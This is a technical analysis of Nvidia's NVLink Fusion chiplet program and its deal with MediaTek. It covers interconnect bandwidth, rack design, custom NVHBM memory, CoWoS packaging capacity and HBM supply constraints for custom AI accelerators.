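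Faster links may improve performance less than their bandwidth figures suggest, because GPUs also spend time waiting for one another. Devraj and colleagues recorded about 300,000 exchanges while fine-tuning four language models on groups of four or eight Nvidia GPUs. Although the GPUs had identical work in tensor parallelism, they reached the same exchange hundreds to thousands of microseconds apart. The whole 64 MB transfer in the example above takes about 120 microseconds. In a group of eight, waiting for the slowest GPU took up nearly 40 percent of tensor-parallel communication time, and faster links can't shorten that wait.

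Most of the difference came from small variations in how long each GPU took to do its matrix multiplications. Fixing all the GPUs at the same clock speed reduced the waiting but slowed training by up to 14 percent. The slowest GPU changed from one exchange to the next, so replacing a faulty one would not have helped.

The more GPUs a group has, the greater the chance that one of them is late. Devraj and colleagues built this effect into a simulator and found that, to keep communication below 12 percent of training time, a 72-GPU group would need 3.3 times the bandwidth that standard simulations predict. Doubling the group from 72 to 144 GPUs cancelled the communication time saved by doubling the bandwidth from 3.6 to 7.2 TB/s. At the largest switch capacity they simulated, the best group size fell from 96 GPUs to 56.

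These results for large groups are extrapolated from training one model, Llama 3 70B, on eight GPUs. The extrapolation has some support, since a version of the predictive model fitted to four GPUs correctly predicted the variation in computing times across 128. But Llama 3 70B is not a mixture-of-experts model. Nvidia makes its strongest claims about using mixture-of-experts models to answer users' requests, and that work might gain more from a large group.

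### Limits of larger groups

Copper is cheap and uses little power, but electrical signals fade along a cable, and faster signals fade sooner. At NVLink speeds, ordinary copper can span only about one rack. Connecting 144 GPUs would take more than 20,000 cables, which would add over 30 percent to the weight and badly weaken the signals, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. Kyber therefore replaces the cables with a midplane, a large circuit board that the compute trays plug into from one side and the switch trays from the other. It has 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes by pressing three 26-layer boards together.

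The board has proved hard to make. In July 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said that problems with the board had delayed Kyber to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*). SemiAnalysis also said that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap that placed two current racks back to back, after cloud companies objected to the odd design and the work of running it. Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Because an XPU takes so long to develop, a MediaTek customer that starts one now may have to plan for racks that Nvidia has yet to ship.

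Optical fiber carries signals much further than copper, but converting them to light and back takes money and power. Co-packaged optics reduces the loss by placing the converters right beside the switch chip. SemiAnalysis (2026) reported in March that Nvidia would first use it for scale-up in the eight-rack NVL576. By July the firm expected that system to arrive late or only in small numbers. NVIDIA (2026) plans to use both copper and co-packaged optics for the following GPU generation, Feynman.

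Short cables also force the chips close together, which concentrates the heat. Data Center Dynamics reported that when Nvidia presented the Kyber rack in March 2025, Huang put its power consumption at 600 kilowatts. That is about as much as 500 average American homes use. The final figure may be lower, because SemiAnalysis says Nvidia has since canceled the largest version of the Rubin Ultra GPU. Even so, many existing data centers would have to be rebuilt to power and cool such a rack.

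A bigger group also fails more often. If each GPU broke down once in five years on average, a group of eight would lose one about every seven and a half months, and a group of 72 about every 25 days. Cables and switches add to the risk. NVLink 6 lets technicians replace a switch tray while the rack is running, and it can reroute traffic around faults and operate with some trays missing. A job using the failed GPU may still have to restart from its last saved state.

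Some workloads gain little from a scale-up network. A model that fits on one chip doesn't need it, and an operator can serve more users by running independent copies. Larger models can also use pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of chips a run of consecutive layers and passes data between groups only where those runs meet. Meta ran Llama 3.1 405B on two eight-GPU servers this way, with tensor parallelism inside each server. DeepSeek even spread V3's experts across eight servers during training, connected by the ordinary cluster network. A company whose XPU will mostly run smaller models, or whose engineers can work around a slower network as DeepSeek's did, has less reason to pay for NVLink.

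## How NVLink Fusion connects another company's chip

An XPU connects to NVLink through the Fusion chiplet, a small die that Nvidia supplies. The customer's design partner mounts it beside the XPU's own dies in one package. The chiplet converts data from the XPU into NVLink signals and converts incoming signals back. The rest of the program is mostly racks, processors, networks and software that Nvidia already sells with its GPUs, and much of it is optional.

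### From the compute die to the switch

An XPU's compute die holds processing elements, which do the arithmetic, and an internal network that connects them to memory. In the design NVIDIA presented in August 2025, this network also connects to a UCIe interface at the edge of the die. UCIe (Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express) is an open standard for links between dies in the same package. Because the dies are only millimeters apart, UCIe can use many short wires instead of the higher-power SerDes circuits that drive signals along a cable. The Fusion chiplet has a matching UCIe interface.

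Suppose a processing element has to write a number into the memory of another XPU in the rack:

1. The processing element issues a store instruction. The address belongs to the other XPU, so the internal network routes the write to the UCIe interface.
2. The UCIe wires carry it to the Fusion chiplet.
3. The chiplet repackages the write as NVLink data and sends it through a SerDes to one of the rack's switches.
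4. The switch forwards it to the other XPU's chiplet, which converts it back and passes it over UCIe to the compute die and its memory.

A read follows the same path, and the data comes back the other way. The chiplet also handles atomic operations, which read and change a value in one uninterrupted step. It handles the additions that NVLink switches can perform during an all-reduce as well.

The customer decides how deeply to build access to other XPUs' memory into its own XPU. In the simpler version, only the DMA (direct memory access) engines, circuits that copy blocks of data in the background, have this access. Giving the processing elements direct access works better for small, frequent exchanges but requires more changes to the compute die.

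NVLink 6 carries 1.8 TB/s in each direction for every XPU, so the UCIe link must carry at least that much. A full-width UCIe block has 64 data lanes in each direction, which together carry 256 GB/s at 32 gigabits per second per lane. The compute die therefore needs eight such blocks, or fewer if it uses the faster lanes in newer versions of the standard.

The cable side is harder to build. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, explain that NVLink 6 sends 200 gigabits per second in both directions at once over the same wires. Most fast links use separate wires for each direction, but with a shared pair, each end must subtract its own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one. At that rate an XPU needs 72 pairs and a rack of 72 XPUs needs 5,184, which is consistent with the roughly 5,000 cables in Nvidia's Rubin rack. A design partner would struggle to reproduce this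 circuitry from a written specification, which is a practical reason to supply it as a finished part.

The chiplet version that MediaTek will offer can also connect through Nvidia's photonics, which send data as light. Nvidia lists this option without a speed or a date. It would matter most for groups of XPUs that are too spread out for copper links.

### Why the protocol stays closed

The customer designs the processing elements, the internal network and usually the software that runs on them. MediaTek handles the packaging, the physical layout and the supply chain, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA MediaTek Partnership Deepens With $3.5 Billion Investment*. Nvidia supplies the chiplet and keeps the details of NVLink inside it. ServeTheHome describes the chiplet as a "black box" that customers integrate, rather than a design they license.

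This arrangement spares the XPU team a lot of work. Nvidia can change NVLink between generations while the interface to the compute die stays much the same, so a customer might be able to reuse its die with a newer chiplet. The arrangement also protects Nvidia's business, because without access to the protocol, a customer can't build its own NVLink switches or buy compatible ones from a competitor.

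Nvidia promises adopters "the same level of access to NVLink capabilities" that it has. This covers the link's functions, such as reading another chip's memory. Customers still can't inspect or modify the protocol, and they need Nvidia to find faults inside the chiplet.

Nvidia's claim that UCIe also leaves customers free to choose a different connection later is only partly true. The standard covers the wires and how data moves reliably across them, but the messages follow Nvidia's adaptation of CHI (Coherent Hub Interface), a protocol from the British chip designer Arm. Another company's chiplet could fit the same wires but use a different message protocol. The customer would then have to change the compute die or find a chiplet that could translate.

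Patel and colleagues reported that Amazon was developing two versions of its Trainium4 accelerator chip, one for NVLink and one for UALink, a competing scale-up standard. Amazon seems to be doing this to avoid committing to either standard.

### The link to the CPU

NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip) joins processors within one package or on one board, typically a CPU and an accelerator. Unlike the Fusion chiplet's main connection, it does not run through the rack's switches. ServeTheHome notes that it can also join several XPUs. Nvidia's 2025 slides show PCIe as an alternative to C2C, so an XPU can use NVLink without it.

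The main benefit of C2C is that the CPU and accelerator can read and write each other's memory directly, while the hardware keeps their cached copies consistent. Over an ordinary PCIe link, software usually copies data from the CPU's memory to the accelerator's before the accelerator works on it. With C2C, the accelerator can use the CPU's memory as overflow, for example to store the intermediate results of long conversations. That memory is slower than the HBM beside the accelerator but usually larger and cheaper.

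When a CPU and an accelerator share memory, the order in which each sees the other's writes matters. For example, if the CPU writes a result and then sets a flag to show the result is ready, the accelerator must not see the flag first. Different processors have different rules about this order. Nvidia's design lets the CPU and GPU each follow their own rules and supports atomic operations that either can define. If an XPU has its own rules, the customer would have to check that programs behave correctly when it shares data with the CPU.

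Nvidia's slides compare C2C's bandwidth with that of more than 100 lanes of PCIe 6, which would be over 800 GB/s each way. Nvidia's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* claims that C2C is up to six times as energy-efficient as PCIe, but gives no energy figure per bit. Nvidia said C2C used 1.3 picojoules per bit in Grace Hopper, an earlier product. At that rate, moving 900 GB/s takes about 9 watts, and a link that needed six times the energy would take about 56 watts.

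Nvidia's current CPU for this link is Vera. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as an Arm-based chip with 88 cores and eight controllers for LPDDR5X, a low-power memory. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (2026) reports that Vera's successor, Rosa, goes with the Feynman generation of GPUs. The MediaTek announcement names Rosa but not Vera, which suggests that the companies have Feynman-era racks in mind for at least some of MediaTek's customers.

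Customers can also build C2C into their own CPUs. In this case Nvidia does license a design, and the CPU's developer builds part of it into its own die. The CPU must also meet further conditions, which Nvidia set out in August 2026 for RISC-V, an open alternative to the Arm and x86 processor designs. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA RISC-V for NVIDIA GPUs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) lists about 88 PCIe lanes and support for Nvidia's networking software among them, in addition to everything a CPU needs to work with Nvidia GPUs. MediaTek already has experience with C2C because it helped design the GB10 chip, which uses the link to join its CPU and GPU.

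### The rack around the chip

The finished XPUs go into an MGX rack. Nvidia has shared this modular design through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-center hardware. Nvidia's 2025 slides show XPUs in the same positions as its own GPUs. Each board holds two accelerators, a CPU and network adapters, and a full rack has 36 boards, for a total of 72 accelerators. The power shelves, coolant pipes and copper spine can come from the suppliers that make them for Nvidia's racks.

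Jack Luoh of Quanta Computer, a Taiwanese server manufacturer, said his company had automated almost all assembly of Vera Rubin racks and could reuse most of that investment for XPU racks. Trays in the reference design have no internal fans, cables or hoses, and a technician can remove a tray while the rest of the rack runs. To get these benefits, a customer has to make its XPU fit the power, cooling and space that Nvidia planned for a GPU.

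Using the same rack for both types of chip also makes a data center easier to plan. An operator can build the hall and install Nvidia GPUs, then add XPUs when they are ready. Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data-center business, said the program's main value is that it separates the data center's schedule from the XPU's.

The 72-chip group size comes more from the rack than from the link. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to connect racks using active electrical cables, which strengthen the signal, to form groups of 144 or more Trainium4 chips.

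To connect racks, Nvidia offers ConnectX network adapters, BlueField processors for networking and storage, and Spectrum-X Ethernet switches, but customers don't have to use them. Amazon will use Trainium4 with its own Elastic Fabric Adapter and its Nitro cards, which handle networking and security. d-Matrix, an American startup that designs chips for running AI models, chose Nvidia's CPUs, adapters and switches for its upcoming Raptor XPU, according to Nvidia.

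### Which software works

Nvidia's communication and management software can run with a non-Nvidia chip, but a CUDA program still needs an Nvidia GPU. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and most AI developers have used it directly or through other tools. A CUDA program has a part for the CPU and a part for the GPU. The GPU part consists of instructions for Nvidia's hardware, which an XPU cannot execute even when it is connected to NVLink. A custom CPU can run the CPU part if the system also has an Nvidia GPU. Nvidia offers its hundreds of CUDA-X libraries, which are collections of ready-made routines, for that combination.

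NCCL, Nvidia's library for exchanges such as the all-reduce, is the most useful piece for an XPU. It chooses the route and method for each exchange, and Nvidia has tuned it for ten years. In the August 2025 slides, NCCL sits above two hardware layers, one for GPUs and one for XPUs. These layers hide the differences between the chips, so NCCL does not have to be rewritten for each one. The XPU's driver and a library that connects it to the Fusion chiplet sit underneath.

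Other tools assign memory addresses across the rack, set up routes through the switches, and report faults. NVIDIA also lists Mission Control, which manages whole clusters; Dynamo, which divides the work of answering users' requests among machines; and NIXL, which moves data between those machines. How much of each tool works on a given XPU will depend on the support that the XPU's developer writes.

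The customer still has to provide a compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the XPU, and fast routines for the model's main calculations. These make up most of the software work. A developer who uses PyTorch, a popular framework for building models, may be able to move a model to an XPU with few changes, but only if the chip's owner has made PyTorch run well on it. NVLink Fusion does not do that work for the owner. Patel and colleagues reported that in late 2025 Amazon was building a new PyTorch connection for Trainium and planned to open much of its software to outside developers.

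### Whether the system still needs an Nvidia processor

When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, it described systems that combined either Nvidia GPUs with a custom CPU or Nvidia CPUs with a custom accelerator. Either way, the customer had to buy Nvidia processors. Dion Harris, an Nvidia director, said these were the only configurations the company was discussing and called them "a starting point", according to CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025).

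Nvidia had dropped the condition by August 2025, or at least stopped presenting it as one. Yang (2025) reported the change from the Hot Chips conference in *NVIDIA explains that NVLink Fusion is not limited to NVIDIA products*. Nvidia's slides from that month offer custom alternatives for the CPU, accelerator, network adapter and scale-out switch, leaving only the NVLink switch without one.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced that Amazon would use its own Graviton CPUs in Trainium4 racks, and said adopters could use "as little or much of the platform as they want". ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments* pointed out that Nvidia could now sell chiplets and switches for racks whose CPU, accelerator and network card all came from other companies. The MediaTek announcement also leaves the choice of processor open, offering C2C for Rosa "and other compatible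 processors".

A system can use NVLink without an Nvidia CPU or GPU, but it still needs Nvidia's chiplets and switches.

The table compares NVLink Fusion at launch with the version in the MediaTek deal. The 2025 bandwidth figure comes from Marvell (2025), which announced its adoption of NVLink Fusion on the day of the launch.

| | Launch, May 2025 | MediaTek deal, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per XPU, both directions | Up to 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s with NVLink 6; no figure for later generations |
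| Connection from the chiplet | Copper | Copper or optical |
| Processors | At least one type from Nvidia | Customer may supply both CPU and XPU |
| Nvidia CPU on offer | Grace | Vera now, Rosa later |
| Memory | Left to the customer | NVHBM available |

Nvidia lists the bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per XPU on its product page but as 3 TB/s in its article on d-Matrix. Both figures are for the same generation of NVLink, and the article does not explain the difference.

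### Can XPUs and GPUs share one NVLink group?

Nvidia has announced no system in which XPUs and its GPUs exchange data through the same NVLink switches. It describes mixed installations as having separate racks for each. d-Matrix, for example, plans to put its XPUs in their own group and run those racks alongside Nvidia's GPU racks. Nvidia promised in an early version of the product page that custom XPUs would "integrate seamlessly with GPUs". In a later version, it wrote that "XPU systems" would integrate with its "GPU rack-scale systems", which is more consistent with separate racks.

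There is no obvious electrical barrier to putting both kinds of chip in one group, since both send NVLink signals to the same switches, and Nvidia's software has layers for both. But the chips would need compatible ways of ordering memory operations, representing numbers and recovering from errors. Balancing work between them would also be awkward, because in tensor parallelism every chip waits for the slowest. Nvidia has not ruled out shared groups, and a customer who needs one should ask for a demonstration before designing a chip around it.

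Separate racks are enough for the main use Nvidia proposes, disaggregated inference, in which one group of chips processes the user's prompt and another generates the answer. The first group must send the second the key-value cache, the intermediate results that let it continue without processing the prompt again. For Llama 3.1 405B, at two bytes per value, the cache takes up about 0.5 MB per token, or 1 GB for a prompt of 2,000 tokens. A single 800-gigabit network port can send that in about 10 milliseconds, and each request needs only one such transfer. The hundreds of exchanges between chips running the model stay within each rack.

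### What "prevalidated" covers

Nvidia describes the platform as "prebuilt, prequalified and system-prevalidated". This description covers the parts around the XPU, such as the chiplet, the C2C link, the memory and the rack. The companies have not published a list of tests, the test conditions, or a guarantee for a customer's finished product.

Nvidia can test its chiplet with its switches before any customer adopts it, and it has already run the rack with GPUs. That should remove some common causes of delay, including switches that don't work with a new SerDes and cooling systems that need another redesign. Nvidia also provides diagnostic programs that check trays as they leave the factory and test the NVLink network once the rack is complete.

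Because the compute die is new, the customer and MediaTek will have to show that it exchanges data correctly with the chiplet over UCIe, at full speed and across the package's temperature range. They also have to check that the package doesn't warp as its different materials heat up, and that the power supply can handle thousands of processing elements starting at once. Then they must run real models for long enough to find rare errors, such as those that occur when two XPUs update the same memory address at almost the same moment.

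Patel and colleagues thought the chiplet added integration and validation work and could delay the NVLink version of Trainium4. This is compatible with Nvidia's claim, because a ready-made chiplet can take less work than building a scale-up network from scratch but more than using a link the customer already knows. Amazon had such a link, since it had connected earlier Trainium chips without NVLink. The comparison is more favorable to Nvidia for a company building its first XPU.

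### What it costs

Nvidia has claimed "low latency, area and power overhead" for the design but has not published the Fusion chiplet's size, power consumption or added delay. The UCIe standard provides a basis for estimating how much die edge and power the link between the two dies would need. Its original targets for advanced packaging were about 1.3 TB/s per millimeter of die edge, counting both directions, and 0.25 picojoules per bit. At those rates, a 3.6 TB/s link would take up slightly under 3 millimeters of the compute die's edge and use about 7 watts.

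Both are modest amounts for a large accelerator, although HBM and other connections also need space along the same edge. The chiplet's SerDes probably use far more power than the UCIe link because they drive signals across the rack. An XPU with any other scale-up network of the same speed would also need SerDes, so only part of this overhead comes from choosing NVLink Fusion.

UCIe adds latency twice, once in each package. The standard's target is about two nanoseconds per crossing, which is negligible compared with the microseconds that software allows for an all-reduce. How long the chiplet takes to convert messages to NVLink is unknown. Nvidia claims that transfers between XPUs take a third as long as over "off-the-shelf Ethernet" and that NVLink handles ten times as many packets per second, which helps when messages are small. It doesn't identify the Ethernet equipment, give the times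 in nanoseconds, or say whether it measured XPUs with Fusion chiplets or inferred the result from GPUs.

Neither the chiplet's price nor the license fee is public. d-Matrix did not disclose the financial terms of its agreement, according to ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion* (2026). Patel and colleagues believed that Amazon had negotiated good terms and was unlikely to pay Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75 percent. At a 50 percent margin, the same part would sell for half as much. Smaller customers would have less bargaining power than Amazon, and those that buy through MediaTek will also pay MediaTek.

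Nvidia says that developing a scale-up network and rack independently can cost billions of dollars, take years, and require managing dozens of suppliers and hundreds of thousands of components.

Customers also depend on Nvidia's schedule. Nvidia offers NVLink Fusion with each generation of its racks, and its 2025 roadmap shows a new generation every year. XPU designers have to choose a chiplet long before they can test it in a finished rack. They have to wait if Nvidia is late, and if their own chip is late, it may reach the market with an older link than Nvidia's newest GPUs have.

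Patel and colleagues predicted such a gap for Trainium4, partly because most of the Nvidia engineers who specialize in circuits like SerDes would be busy with the Vera Rubin launch. The dates so far support their prediction. Amazon made Vera Rubin systems available on 1 December 2026 and expects Trainium4 systems to start entering production in the second half of 2027, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026). Both use NVLink 6, but on this schedule Trainium4 will arrive at least seven months after Vera Rubin, in the year for which Nvidia has planned NVLink 7.

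### Working silicon

Nvidia had finished designing a Fusion chiplet and sent it for manufacture by May 2025, Harris told reporters at the launch. The NVLink 6 chiplet has to be twice as fast as the version Marvell described then. Neither Nvidia nor a customer has published measurements from an XPU that uses either chiplet.

Trainium4 is the closest to production. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said on 1 December 2026 that the performance "we're seeing" at chip level was higher than the company had projected a year earlier. That probably means Amazon has working samples, but two versions of the chip are in development, and the samples may not be the ones with NVLink. Amazon has not reported the harder test, in which a full rack of 72 XPUs exchanges data through Nvidia's switches.

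## Memory, packaging and manufacture of a custom chip

Before an XPU with a Fusion chiplet can run a model, someone has to supply its memory, join all the parts in one package and manufacture the result in volume. Nvidia designed NVHBM to improve the memory, but the MediaTek deal does much less to secure enough memory and packaging.

### How high-bandwidth memory works

An HBM stack is a set of memory dies stacked on a base die. The memory dies are DRAM, the type of memory that computers use as main memory. Vertical connections called through-silicon vias run through the stack, and the base die passes data between them and the processor. In Nvidia's B300 server, each Micron stack has 12 memory dies of 3 GB each, for a total of 36 GB, according to TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300*.

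HBM is fast because it moves data over many connections at once. JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It specifies 2,048 data connections per stack, each running at up to 8 gigabits per second, as Business Wire reported. Together they carry up to 2,048 gigabytes per second.

The wiring in an ordinary package substrate is too coarse for that many connections, so manufacturers mount the processor and its HBM side by side on a silicon interposer, a thin sheet with much finer wiring. TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) packaging can use such an interposer. Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where two dies connect.

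Each stack also needs a stretch of the processor's edge for its connections. Chip factories can't print a die above a certain size, which limits the length of that edge, and a larger interposer doesn't extend it. *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (Yoon, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this limited "shoreline" as a barrier to adding more stacks.

### Why memory limits how fast a model writes

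Because a chip has to read parameters from memory for each token, the least time per token is

t = (W + K)/B

where t is the time in seconds, W is the amount of parameter data in bytes, K is the size of the key-value cache (the saved results from earlier tokens) in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.

Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller version of the 405B model, has 70 billion parameters, which occupy 140 GB at two bytes each. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight HBM4 stacks for Nvidia's Rubin GPU. At the HBM4 standard's speed, eight stacks supply about 16.4 TB/s. With a short prompt the cache is negligible, but reading the parameters takes at least 8.5 milliseconds per token, so a single user gets at most 117 tokens a second. Each token requires about 140 billion operations. A chip capable of 2,000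 trillion operations a second could do them in 0.07 milliseconds and would be idle for the other 99 percent of the time while data arrived from memory.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together, because reading the parameters once then produces a token for each user. Each user's cache must still be read separately. If 32 users are each 10,000 tokens into a conversation, their caches add about 105 GB to the data read in each round. A round then takes 15 milliseconds and produces 32 tokens, or roughly 2,100 a second in total, but each user gets only 67 a second.

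Mixture-of-experts models gain less from serving users together because different tokens need different experts, and the chip has to read all of those experts. Yoon and colleagues profiled one such model, GPT-OSS-120B, on an H100 and found that the GPU's matrix units stayed below 16 percent utilization in its mixture-of-experts layers until each expert had enough tokens to process.

Faster memory doesn't always make a model proportionally faster. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. Nvidia's L4, a GPU with 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, reached 81 percent of that peak. The H100 reached only 27 percent of its 3,350 GB/s, so it was less than four times as fast despite having eleven times the bandwidth. Larger models probably come closer to peak bandwidth, because reading their parameters takes longer relative to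 fixed delays.

### What NVHBM changes

A memory controller decides the order of reads and writes. It also refreshes the DRAM cells, which would otherwise lose their data within a fraction of a second. With standard HBM, the controller is on the XPU's compute die, beside the physical layer (PHY), the circuits that drive the connections to the memory stack. NVHBM, which Nvidia announced on 26 August 2026, moves the controller into the stack's base die. The link between the XPU and the stack then no longer has to follow the JEDEC standard, and Nvidia uses a narrower, faster link that takes up less of the XPU.

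In its technical account, NVIDIA claims these improvements over standard HBM4E, the generation after HBM4:

- up to 30 percent more bandwidth per stack;
- up to 15 percent less power for the HBM;
- up to 67 percent less area for the PHY and its supporting circuits;
- up to 25 percent more area for computation, although the same article also gives 30 percent;
- 30 percent higher overall performance per XPU.

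According to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use*, HBM4E was still at the sampling stage when Nvidia made the comparison, and its launch was expected in 2027. Nvidia did not publish the HBM4E speed or the XPU design it used as a baseline. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) concludes that outsiders can check only the 67 percent figure, which follows from the number of connections.

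The area gain depends heavily on how much of the XPU's die the memory interface occupies. Cutting the interface by 67 percent gives everything else 25 percent more room only if the interface originally took up about 27 percent of the die. An XPU with fewer memory stacks would gain less.

The power saving is modest. Nvidia says it would make room for up to 15,000 more XPUs in a one-gigawatt data center of 2,000-watt XPUs. Such a center could run at most 500,000, so the gain is 3 percent. That requires saving about 60 watts per XPU, which implies that the HBM uses around 400 watts. Ma and Patterson put the power use of an HBM4 stack at roughly 40 watts, or 320 watts for eight stacks. HBM4E may well use more, so Nvidia's figure is plausible.

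Nvidia attributes the 30 percent overall gain to the combination of bandwidth, area and power. A workload limited entirely by memory would gain 30 percent from the bandwidth alone, and the extra computing circuits would add nothing. In the Llama example, 30 percent more bandwidth would shorten the minimum time per token by 23 percent.

Nvidia has not given a date for the first NVHBM stacks. It says the memory uses the same technology as its future GPUs and will come from several manufacturers, which it did not name in August. In October, Business Standard's *Samsung to tap TSMC technology for Nvidia's custom memory chips* (2026) relayed a Seoul Economic Daily report that Nvidia had asked Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process for the base dies. According to the report, Samsung had agreed. Samsung declined to comment to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

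Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, is the first named customer. Counterpoint Research says it will begin with Trainium4, but NVIDIA linked only NVLink Fusion to that chip. NVIDIA quoted Annapurna on "future AWS infrastructure designs".

### Other custom base dies

Counterpoint Research says Marvell specified this architecture before Nvidia, in December 2024, and in more detail. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) also discusses custom HBM plans at OpenAI and AMD. The Marvell figures below come from *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions* (Tom's Hardware).

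| | Standard HBM | NVHBM | Marvell's custom HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base die designer | Memory maker | Nvidia | Marvell, with memory makers |
| Controller | On the XPU | In the base die | In the base die |
| Claimed gain in XPU area or logic | Baseline | Up to 25% | Up to 25% |
| Claimed power saving | Baseline | Up to 15% of HBM power | Up to 70% of interface power |
| Named customer for the custom design | Not applicable | Annapurna Labs | None |

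The two power figures are not comparable because the interface accounts for only part of HBM's power use. Marvell also claims its smaller interface could make room for up to 33 percent more stacks.

Yoon and colleagues at SK Hynix have proposed going much further, by putting processing circuits in the base dies of 16 HBM stacks and removing the central processor. They estimate up to 4.65 times the token output of existing designs, but they have only modeled the chip.

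### Better memory, fewer alternatives

With standard HBM, an XPU designer can buy from any of the three large memory makers, but each maker's stacks need separate testing with the XPU. NVHBM should reduce that testing because every maker builds the same Nvidia base die. It also spares the XPU team from developing or licensing a controller, which few customers are likely to consider a distinguishing feature of their chip.

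In return, the customer depends on Nvidia to design its memory as well as its network. A compute die made for NVHBM has neither its own controller nor a standard interface, so switching to ordinary HBM would require redesigning part of the die and manufacturing it again. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* (2026) notes that Nvidia offers the memory only to its custom-chip partners. A company that later chose another scale-up network might therefore have to change its memory too.

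MediaTek's customers probably don't have to use NVHBM. The joint announcement says they can adapt the memory to their needs, and Nvidia describes NVHBM as a complement to NVLink Fusion. Standard HBM may be the safer choice for a chip that mostly processes prompts, since computation limits that work more often than memory bandwidth does.

### From a finished design to a working rack

Nvidia and MediaTek have not said which factories will build the XPUs. The table combines what they have announced with the companies' usual arrangements.

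| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical design | Engineers position the circuits, route the wires and check timing and power | MediaTek, using the customer's design |
| Tape-out | MediaTek sends the layout to the factory, which prepares the masks that carry its pattern | MediaTek and TSMC |
| Fabrication | The factory prints the circuits on silicon wafers, layer by layer | TSMC |
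| Memory production | Memory makers stack DRAM on base dies | Probably Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | A packager joins the XPU dies, Fusion chiplet and HBM | TSMC or a specialist such as ASE |
| Testing | Test equipment checks the dies and then the finished package | MediaTek with TSMC and testing firms |
| Board and rack | Server makers mount the packages and assemble the racks | Firms such as Quanta, using Nvidia's MGX design |

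TrendForce names ASE and Sigurd, two Taiwanese companies, among the packaging partners that could benefit from the deal.

Mistakes become much more expensive after tape-out. Fabrication on an advanced process usually takes three months or more, and a fault in the compute die can require new masks and another run. MediaTek and the customer can use the wait to prepare test programs, boards and software, but they can't be sure the chip works until samples return.

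Factories test the dies before packaging because one bad part can ruin everything joined to it. Chen reported in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026) that TSMC's CoWoS yields exceed 98 percent. At a 98 percent yield, packaging 100,000 XPUs with eight memory stacks each would still lose 2,000 packages and up to 16,000 stacks.

Each supplier's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must pass performance tests with the AI chip and a separate validation in the CoWoS package, according to a TrendForce analyst cited in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM* (郑, 2026). Nvidia can do only part of this testing in advance, as with the Fusion chiplet.

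### How shortages delay a chip

A package can't be completed until all its parts are available. Suppose a customer has 10,000 good XPU dies that need eight HBM stacks each, but receives only 60,000 stacks. It can finish 7,500 XPUs, and the other 2,500 dies have to wait. Dies also have to wait if the memory arrives but the packaging line is full.

CoWoS lines were full through much of 2026. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described capacity as "extremely tight", according to Wang's *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (2026). AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) estimates that capacity will reach 130,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and says TSMC plans to double that by 2028. Expansion takes time because packaging equipment now takes about eight months to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*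 (2026) reports that TSMC may raise its packaging prices by up to a fifth, which the company has not confirmed.

A new XPU needs only a small part of this capacity. If one wafer provides interposers for 15 large packages, 300,000 XPUs a year require 20,000 wafers, or 1.3 percent of annual output at 130,000 wafers a month. Even this share is hard to secure because Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging, as Chen reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026), although Amazon has recently obtained more 3-nanometer capacity.

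Customers have other packaging options, including Intel's EMIB and independent firms such as Amkor. But changing the packaging technology late in a project means redesigning the package and validating the HBM again.

HBM is scarce as well. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while that of older DDR4 memory fell, and overall memory prices jumped in 2026. Broadcom, MediaTek's larger competitor, told investors in September that its AI forecasts for 2027 and 2028 relied on supplies it had already secured. It could raise those forecasts if it obtained more substrates, HBM and advanced manufacturing capacity, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

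### Does the deal include any of Nvidia's supply?

In the announcement, NVIDIA says MediaTek's customers can rely on the two companies for "packaging, manufacturing and rack-scale technologies", but it promises no quantities and reserves no wafers, packaging or HBM for them.

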